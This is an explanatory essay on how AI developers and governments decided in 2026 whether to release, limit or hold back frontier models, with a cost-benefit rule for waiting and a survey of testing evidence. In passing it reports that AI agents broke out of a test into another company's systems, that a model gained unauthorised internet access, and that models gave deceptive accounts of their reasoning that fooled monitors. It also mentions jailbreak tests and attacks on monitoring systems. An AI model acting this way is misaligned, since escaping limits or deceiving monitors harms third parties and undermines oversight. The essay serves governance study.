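# How institutions decide whether to release or hold back frontier AI when time is short

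## What the decision is and who takes it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that one system can perform a wide range of tasks. Earlier "narrow" AI did a single job, such as recognising faces. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, built many of the frontier models of 2026. OpenAI makes the GPT series, and Anthropic's strongest Claude models are called Mythos and Fable. Frontier models are hard to clear for use because they can do so many things. A model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding its weaknesses, and nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask a model to do.

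A deploy-or-constrain decision is a choice to release, use, limit, delay, stop or withdraw an AI model. Decision-makers can err by going ahead with a model that causes serious harm (a missed danger) or by holding back one that was safe enough (a false alarm).

In older industries, the decision to deploy comes near the end of an orderly process. Ziosi and colleagues list the usual stages of risk management as planning, which includes setting how much risk is acceptable; identifying the risks; analysing their likelihood and severity; evaluating the results against the criteria; and mitigating until the risk is acceptable. The decision to deploy is part of evaluation. They add that most AI-specific standards predate frontier models, and that developers' emerging practices often fit poorly with established ones. One reason is that a frontier model can cause harm well before it goes on sale, so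 the decision comes up several times.

### Where a hold can fall

A hold is a decision not to start or continue training, internal use or release until the developer has met some condition. It can be made at any of six points: before pretraining, during training, before internal deployment, before limited release, before general release, and after release.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model extracts patterns from a very large body of data. No dangerous system exists yet, so a hold at this point gives the developer time to prepare for one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a hold on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and left its current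 models available. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make a model work) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend.

Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. By this stage the model may be running programs and using tools, and training and testing alone can cause harm. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework is a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking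 dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. "Critical" is one of its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for a stated response. The Chinese outlet Yicai reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest deployment-bound models for two weeks and was still holding its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited and unauthorised access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use as well as training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

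Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public has it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders seldom see this decision, and it may be the one that worries staff most. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the models' power and human control of them. Some of the debate was about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not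 make it safe.

Limited release gives access to selected users, or blocks some capabilities, before or instead of general release. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to widen access over the following days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. General release is what the public usually has in mind. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from general release in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.

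News reports often confuse these points. Johnson's opening lines present Anthropic's six weeks as a delay to public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the pause on general release from the later start of pretraining, as Amodei does.

After release, the remaining option is recall, which means withdrawing the model from users. How well recall works depends on where the weights are. If the model runs only on servers that the developer controls, the developer can add a filter, cut off a customer or switch the model off for everyone. Once the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page but cannot collect the copies, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for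 safety slowdown* describes such "open-weight" models as pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. Developers cannot recall stolen weights either, which is why Anthropic treats security as a reason to delay a model that it has not yet begun to train.

### Who decides

At the first three points the developer decides, which in practice means its chief executive and a few senior colleagues. Companies also have safety committees, which typically weigh the test results and make a recommendation, and boards of directors, which oversee the chief executive and can replace him. Advice and oversight are different from stop authority, the power to halt a model, so a committee may have a lot of influence without having that authority.

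Governments intervene mainly around release, by request or by order. Axios dates the change in the United States to 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. The disclosure pushed the Trump administration into what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper. Later in the year, the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5 after its release, then let it return. Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test frontier models, but a testing body may not have the power to stop anything. Johnson reports Amodei's suggestion that new legislation could empower a federal standards centre to determine when a pause in training is warranted, so the centre presumably lacks a clear power to do this now.

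Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. In 2026, holding a model back before release was almost entirely voluntary. His proposed law would add testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the law would also block training or deployment beyond certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

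### How much time there is

A hold is easier to arrange when the next model is years away, but in the autumn of 2026 new models were arriving weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the limited release of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter. If checking time, the time needed to test a model well enough to decide whether to release it, is longer than the time needed to build the next model, the successor will already exist when the decision is made.

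The pace of improvement has risen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, KTVU reports. The estimate covers one company and the kind of task that AI handles best, and METR was contracted to do the review, so the figure should not be taken to represent all AI progress. But it draws on data that outsiders rarely see.

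Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Code is only part of research, and the figure does not show that Claude chooses what to build. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance and the time between decisions shrinks further.

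Anthropic is trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI's two Astra releases were 75 days apart. The trial lasts less than a fifth of that product cycle, so it mostly tests whether a company can keep such a rule. The legal requirement would last about a whole cycle, which would change the pace of development.

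Public institutions are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a day to say hello.

### The decisions of April to December 2026

The table lists the main holds, limits and withdrawals. Where a company disclosed a decision only afterwards, the date is that of the disclosure.

| Date | Who decided | Model or activity | For how long |
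|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (disclosed) | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June |
| Mid-2026 | US government | Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after release | Temporary; the model returned |
| 18 August (disclosed) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest deployment-bound models | Two weeks |
| 18 August (disclosed) | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
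| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, opened first to selected organisations | Days, by OpenAI's plan |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | General release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| 30 November (disclosed) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |
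| 30 November (disclosed) | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| 30 November (disclosed) | Anthropic | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training, as a trial |

Developers took ten of these eleven decisions, and most of the dates depend on their own statements. The February-to-June dates for Mythos, for example, come from a post by Amodei, as reported in the newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The objection is fair, but the newsletter also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries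 legal risk. It concludes that something in the schedule really did change. The holds were also narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found specific safety measures at both companies and no general halt to releases at either.

### What an institution needs in order to decide

An institution's capacity to make this kind of decision consists of information, authority, independence, time and the ability to reverse the decision. A company committee, a board and a government agency can each have some of these and lack the rest.

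Information means knowing what the model can do, how it behaves and what safeguards surround it. Developers have most of this information, but not all of it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the Mills report, the most advanced internal models sometimes give deceptive explanations of their reasoning that satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders depend on developers for access. Some are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organisations now doing this at Anthropic. The extent of the access is disputed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in but argues that they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

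Authority is the power to make a decision binding, and stop authority is its strongest form. An evaluator with excellent information but no authority can only warn, publish or resign. A government is in an equally awkward position if it can order a recall but has to rely on the developer's account of what the model does.

A decision-maker is independent if they lose nothing by saying no to a release. Chief executives are not independent in this sense, whatever their intentions. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The company has also had public shareholders to answer to since 19 November.

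Whether time is short depends on how many days remain before a release date or a rival's launch and how many days a proper check requires. OpenAI's September pause shows that a check can be quick when a developer stops everything else. By the company's account in The Tribune, its teams took 11 days to set AI agents looking for ways out of its research environments, find previously unknown weaknesses and repair them. A body that can order a hold can also give itself more time, which partly makes up for a tight schedule.

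The harder a release is to reverse, the better the first decision has to be. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the approving body can grant conditional approval, which lapses or which it withdraws unless further evidence arrives. The developer can then correct a modest error within days, though any harm done in the meantime remains. Published weights can't be withdrawn in this way, so any checks have to happen before publication.

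## How to weigh going ahead against waiting

A developer can nearly always learn more about a model by testing it for another week, so "wait until we know more" is of little use as a rule for deciding when to release. At some point, the harm from another week's delay outweighs the value of what the developer would learn. Finding that point means comparing a missed danger with a false alarm, which is difficult because the two errors hurt different people.

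### Who pays for each error

When a developer releases a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The same is true of a dangerous test, such as the OpenAI test that harmed Hugging Face in July. When a false alarm delays a release, the developer loses revenue, and the people who would have used the model lose its benefits. For example, a security team might have used it to find a flaw in its own software a month sooner. These people seldom learn what they missed.

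Releasing a dangerous model is a more visible mistake to the public than holding back a safe one. When a released model causes harm, reporters can identify the date, the victims and whoever approved the release. When an agency blocks a safe model, there is almost nothing to report. If an agency blocks ten models and only one was dangerous, neither the agency nor its critics can show which one it was.

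Companies and officials have opposite incentives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that pushes its technology further than society would want because it either escapes some of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains. An official who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful products tends to hold back too much, a familiar complaint about agencies that review new drugs. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than on the outcome.

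### A simple rule for waiting

Suppose a model is ready, and the developer can either release it now or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous and *H* the harm it would do if it is. The check takes *d* weeks, and each week of delay causes a loss of *c*. It detects a dangerous model with probability *s* and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f*. A false alarm causes a loss of *F* through further delay and needless repairs.

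Releasing now has an expected cost of *p·H*, the chance of the harm times its size. Checking first has three costs. The delay costs *c·d* whatever the result. Some dangerous models get through anyway, at an expected cost of *p*·(1 − *s*)·*H*. And false alarms add (1 − *p*)·*f·F*. Subtracting the cost of checking from the cost of releasing shows that waiting pays when

*p·s·H* > *c·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f·F*

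The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

The rule assumes that every danger found is averted, but a developer may find a problem and release the model anyway, or fix it badly. If the developer acts on only half of the real dangers that its tests find, the left side of the rule halves. The model may also cause harm during the check, as OpenAI's agents did. Because the rule compares only releasing now with checking first, it also assumes that the model would be worth releasing if no check were possible, meaning that its benefits exceed *p·H*.

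An invented example shows how the sum works. The unit could be millions of dollars. Let *p* = 0.02, *H* = 10,000, *s* = 0.6, *c* = 10, *d* = 6, *f* = 0.1 and *F* = 200. The check prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 120 of expected harm. The delay costs 60 and false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.1 × 200 = 19.6, for a total of 79.6. This is less than 120, so the developer should wait. But the answer could easily change, as the table shows by varying one input at a time.

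| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 79.6 | Wait |
| The check finds 30% of dangers | 60 | 79.6 | Release |
| Recall averts half the harm | 60 | 79.6 | Release |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 60 | 79.8 | Release |
| The check takes 11 weeks | 120 | 129.6 | Release |
| The decision-maker counts a tenth of the harm | 12 | 79.6 | Release |
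| The decision-maker ignores delay and false alarms | 120 | 0 | Wait |

A weaker check makes release the better choice, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The break-even value of *s* is about 0.40. Below that, the check achieves too little to justify a six-week delay. This doesn't reward developers for having bad tests, because a better test is still valuable. Moving *s* from 0.3 to 0.6 saves 40.4 on this model alone, so the developer should be willing to spend up to that much on the better test.

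Testers usually find the obvious problems first, so they tend to find less as a check goes on. In the example, the loss from waiting an extra week is 10 and the expected harm at stake is 200. The week is therefore worth taking only if it raises the chance of finding a danger by at least five percentage points, assuming the false-alarm rate stays the same. Each Friday, a developer could ask its testers whether another week would do that, which is easier to answer than whether the model is safe.

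Being able to recall a model after release weakens the case for waiting. If the developer can switch a dangerous model off in time to avert half the harm, *H* falls to 5,000 and the original check no longer justifies its six-week delay. It would have to find about 80% of dangers to do so. The same model therefore deserves a longer check if the developer plans to publish its weights, which can't be recalled, than if it will run only on the developer's servers. But the developer should be honest about how much harm recall would avert, because it does little against an attack that is over in an hour.

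In the table's last two rows, the decision again depends on who bears the losses. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm releases the model, while an official who bears none of the losses from delay would hold it for as long as the check took. They could agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite decisions.

### Option value

The check in the example was worth doing because the developer learned something from it and a recall could not repair all the harm. Economists thinking about land identified the same two conditions in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that waiting has extra value when nobody can undo a step and information is coming. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea with the same name.

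Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns at the start of the second period how much each use is worth. An owner who waits can choose after learning. Traditional cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain future with its average and chooses at the outset, a habit to which Fisher cheerfully admits. If *B₀* and *B₁* are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E means the average over what may happen, the gap between the two methods is

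E[max(*B₀*, *B₁*)] − max(E[*B₀*], E[*B₁*])

This is never negative, because someone who picks the better use in each case can't do worse on average than someone who picks one use in advance and sticks to it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may turn out to be precious or ordinary. Keeping it is worth 320 if it is precious and 60 if it is ordinary, while clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out ends up with 320 or 140, which averages 230 at even odds. An owner who commits at the start to preserving the forest forever ends up with 320 or 60, which averages 190. The difference of 40 comes entirely from deciding later.

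The rule for waiting already includes option value, so the cautious side would count the check twice by adding option value as a bonus. The OECD similarly warns against listing it as a separate benefit. As Fisher points out, the right to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn by postponing. The left side of the rule is zero if *s* is zero or if recall could repair all the harm.

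Estimates of option value vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn first accounted for more than 75% of what the clean-up was worth to them. Neither result transfers to AI, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume option value is always large.

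Software also differs from land in how people learn about it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the 1974 result applies where information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. A developer can learn some things about a model without releasing it, by testing it privately. It learns other things only when many people use the model for purposes that no tester thought of, and holding the model back delays that learning.

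Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that can learn in two ways. It can scale its technology up, which is irreversible, or let time pass, which postpones the gains. They ask what a regulator should do if it knows neither how the company learns nor how far the company's interests differ from society's. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. In the model, society is no worse off if the company goes slower than the cap, because scaling up less today keeps open the choice to stop tomorrow.

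The regulator in this model decides how much further the company may go this month, so it need not choose between release and a hold. Two of the model's assumptions are strong. The first is that the level of the technology can never fall, which rules out a recall. This suits published weights better than an AI model on the developer's own servers. The second is that the regulator can enforce its cap completely, which fits very few cases in 2026, when most holds were voluntary.

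A developer that accepts the need for a pause still has to decide when to take it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that safety knowledge grows with research but loses value as models become more capable, because a method that works on one model may not work on its successor. If the rate of loss is δ, knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−δΔF) of its value after a capability gain of ΔF. When δ is 0.5, for example, it keeps about 61% of its value after one unit of gain. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. Both effects favour a later pause, but pausing later leaves the models built in the meantime less protected. If research is equally productive throughout and knowledge transfers fully, it is best to do the safety research first.

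Anthropic's hold on pretraining was meant to allow work on protection against theft and on alignment. By this reasoning, an early pause suits the first purpose better, because protection against theft probably carries over well from one model to the next, while alignment methods may not. The case for doing alignment work early is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the early models are themselves dangerous.

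### When delay cannot be undone either

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a company postpones drilling for oil by five years, people can never recover the use they would have had of that oil in those years. He contrasts two attitudes to uncertainty, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". On climate change, acting was for a long time more cautious than waiting, since greenhouse gases accumulate while researchers study them. The OECD identifies two irreversible losses in that case, the money spent on cutting emissions and the climate that existed before the warming. Option value therefore does not always favour holding something back.

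Frontier AI has the same problem in cybersecurity. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer might hold it back for six weeks to make sure criminals cannot misuse it. If attackers get a comparable tool in the meantime, they can break into systems whose owners would have used the model to repair them, and releasing it in week seven won't undo the break-ins. In the invented example, a 1% chance that the delay leads to 5,000 units of such harm adds 50 to the right side. This raises the expected loss from checking to 129.6, so the developer should release the model. A limited release to defenders might avoid this problem, but only if the model reaches enough of them before the attackers are ready.

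This reply can be taken too far. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and accepts that delay often erodes benefits gradually and sometimes misses a key window. These losses are very different. The *c·d* term covers gradual erosion, which is all that most products stand to lose by waiting. Anyone who claims that a window is closing should be able to describe it and say roughly when it will close.

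Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, popularized this dilemma as the "AI deployment problem". In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he asks what a developer should do if it is close to building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. Rushing may cause a global catastrophe, but moving slowly may let someone less careful get there first. Even if the developer's own system turns out to be both powerful and safe, it still has to worry about other developers' systems. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

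Karnofsky's argument rests on three premises: that AI able to automate scientific research may arrive this century, that such systems may develop dangerous aims, and that it may be hard to tell whether they have. If these hold, success means that cautious developers together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones. They can't do that if they stop altogether, or if they do only what is profitable, since much of what he recommends, such as demonstrating dangers to rivals and sharing some findings while guarding others, earns no money. On release, he recommends what he calls defensive deployment, in which a developer releases a system only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then does so urgently, because safe systems can find security holes and help to restrain dangerous ones.

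The difficulty is judging what counts as "unlikely". Karnofsky accepts that in theory a developer should deploy when the risks of holding back exceed the risks of going ahead, but he adds that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems safer than other people's. The minefield argument can therefore be used to justify almost any release. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky strongly rejected the idea that every developer wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers simply want to go fast, a company that says it had no choice has more to explain. Rivals can make delay more harmful, but a developer that relies on this argument should quantify the added harm and include it on the right side of the rule, so that others can challenge the estimate.

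### Urgency and consequences

Few institutions have time to assess every risk in full. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a committee with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, offers a quicker way to sort risks, placing each on a grid by its urgency and potential consequences. Urgency is high when harm is already frequent, spreads fast and leaves little time to intervene. Consequences are serious when harm reaches many people, lasts a long time and is hard to reverse.

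| | Local consequences, easy to correct | Widespread consequences, hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: share reports of incidents, contain the spread, warn and help the people affected | Checks before deployment: test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone, prepare for rollback and human takeover |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: human review, user feedback, periodic checks | Long-term monitoring: track effects on jobs and education, adjust as they appear |

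A model that might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity clearly belongs in the top right corner. Most cases are less obvious, and the World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension. It recommends regular review because it expects risks to move around the grid as dangerous capabilities spread or safeguards improve. A decision-maker can use the grid to pick out the models that need a longer check. But the grid leaves out how well the check works and what would be lost by waiting, so it can't show how long the check should last, and two models in the same corner may call for opposite decisions.

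### Time to build and time to check

Outsiders rarely know how long a proper check takes, so they usually cannot judge whether a developer has allowed enough time for one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish two figures for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. That review should establish what the system can do, where people can no longer trust it, and what remains unexplained. The proposal avoids the phrase "time to understand" because a team can finish its review without fully understanding the system.

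Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned about review debt than about how training time compares with review time. Review debt builds up when a developer trains or deploys one generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the open questions from the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to publish, in advance, a list of what it must finish before taking the next step. Training can take longer than a good review, or the reverse, and no particular ratio between the two marks the point of danger.

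OpenAI's July incident gives one measurement of how long it can take to understand a warning. Its engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later, even with full access to their own systems. OpenAI's two Astra releases were 75 days apart, so a warning that came at the first release and took as long to understand would have left the company about two weeks before the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that two months is typical, and one incident could not show that it is.

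Developers would be tempted to cheat once the numbers mattered. The easiest way would be to declare a review complete before the reviewers understood the system, or to define its scope so narrowly that it left out the hard questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to run both clocks and keep the raw logs. A developer could start alone, as long as it published its definitions and disclosed that it was timing itself. Even accurate timing wouldn't show how good a review was, since a short review can be better than a long one, so outsiders would know *d* but still have to guess *s*.

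### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a value for *p*, and for a new kind of model nobody has one. In the invented example, the answer changes when *p* drops below about 1.3%. Testers would probably struggle to tell a 1% chance of serious danger from a 2% chance, because they have no long record of similar releases to count. The OECD calls this pure uncertainty and notes that waiting may still help if it reveals something about the probabilities. In practice, a committee can first calculate the value of *p* at which the answer changes, and then need only judge whether *p* is above it. Its members may well agree that *p* is above or below 1.3% even if they never agree on its exact value.

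More seriously, checks may work least well on the models that could do the most harm. Karnofsky worries that developers who train a model not to behave dangerously may unwittingly train it to conceal the danger until people can no longer stop it. For such a model, *s* is close to zero and so is the left side of the rule, which means a developer following the rule would release the most dangerous model immediately. The rule fails here because it assumes that the model is worth releasing without a check. When a developer suspects that its tests cannot detect the danger it fears, it should compare *p·H* with the model's whole benefit and be prepared not to release it.

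That comparison also breaks down if the harm has no limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. If *H* is infinite, any check with the slightest chance of finding the danger is worth any delay. But if delay makes it even slightly more likely that a careless developer gets there first, the expected harm from delay is infinite too, and the comparison has no answer. Decision-makers can cap *H* at some very large number, although the cap then determines the result. Or they can leave extinction out of the calculation and set a probability of it that they will not accept, whatever the benefit.

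People may also disagree about what the numbers should measure. Sunstein distinguishes losses that destroy future options from losses that are different in kind, such as the extinction of a species. He objects to treating the second kind as interchangeable with other losses, though he does not think they are infinitely valuable and notes that people do put prices on them. A single *H* for an AI model has to combine stolen money, deaths and perhaps a lasting shift of power to whoever controls the system. One official may count a month's delay to medical research as lives lost, and another as lost sales. More testing will not settle that disagreement, but a decision-maker can at least publish the values it used so that others can substitute their own and see whether the answer changes.

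## Getting evidence before the deadline

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The evidence it had by then is fairly typical of what a developer has when it must decide. It had its own tests of what the model could do and how well the safeguards held, a general risk report from August, a short evaluation by METR, and records of how earlier models had behaved. The rule for waiting treats a check as a single step that takes *d* weeks, but some of this evidence takes days to gather and some takes months, and the slowest often bears on the hardest questions.

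### Tests of the model and its safeguards

A capability test gives the model tasks and scores the results. Developers summarise these tests in a system card, which they publish with the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones. This was partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led the company to rule out help with novel weapons for Mythos 5.1. Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick, which helps under a deadline, but any mistake in judging the predecessor carries over to the new model.

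METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows why testing a model takes longer than the computing alone. METR's staff first connect the model to tools and try it on a small practice set. They then run it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated.

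If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the model might still misbehave once in every 330 requests, and a popular model handles that many very quickly. Failure on a task is also weaker evidence than success. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, so a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong tools.

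Safeguard tests measure whether people can get past a model's protections. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. But when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Much of the protection therefore had to come from the filters around the model. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin on its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce how many harmless requests they blocked, which was itself a small decision about whether to deploy or constrain.

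Outsiders can also attack the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its publications. A three-week test is practical before a deadline if the monitoring changes little from one model to the next. The test shows which of the attempted attacks worked, but it can't rule out that others would.

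### Risk reports and outside evaluation

A risk report is a developer's argument that the combined risk from its models is acceptable. It can bring together evidence that no single test covers, such as how staff use a model and what protects it from theft, but it can also be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

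That review came out on 8 May, about three months after the report. METR's reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had cited the August report in the Opus 5.5 system card to support its view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but METR's review of the section on misalignment appeared four weeks after the model did. A decision-maker who reads a risk report on the day it is published is usually reading the developer's case before anyone has published a response. Thezvi values these reports because they often contain things that embarrass the developer, but he doubts that any legal requirement for them would be hard to game.

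Outside evaluation before release is faster and much narrower. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had remote access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. It would be true to say that an independent body "tested" the model, but readers would probably assume the evaluation was broader than it was.

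METR's longer study of Anthropic shows what more time makes possible. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its own AI development and make its models harder to steal, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The company said in its August report that it did not believe it had reached this threshold, and in September it wrote that its measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR, which had spent 11 weeks working with internal data and staff, then published its finding that progress had roughly doubled.

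Even this did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple split, if the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the gain, AI alone would give a 1.8-fold speed-up, just short of the threshold. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Even the best available measurement can be too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed a threshold in a safety framework.

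The public has less evidence than METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could share its main conclusions and list what was missing, but outsiders have to trust its judgement.

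While METR worked, three unreleased models also finished training, one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Evaluators who spent 11 weeks studying each model would never catch up.

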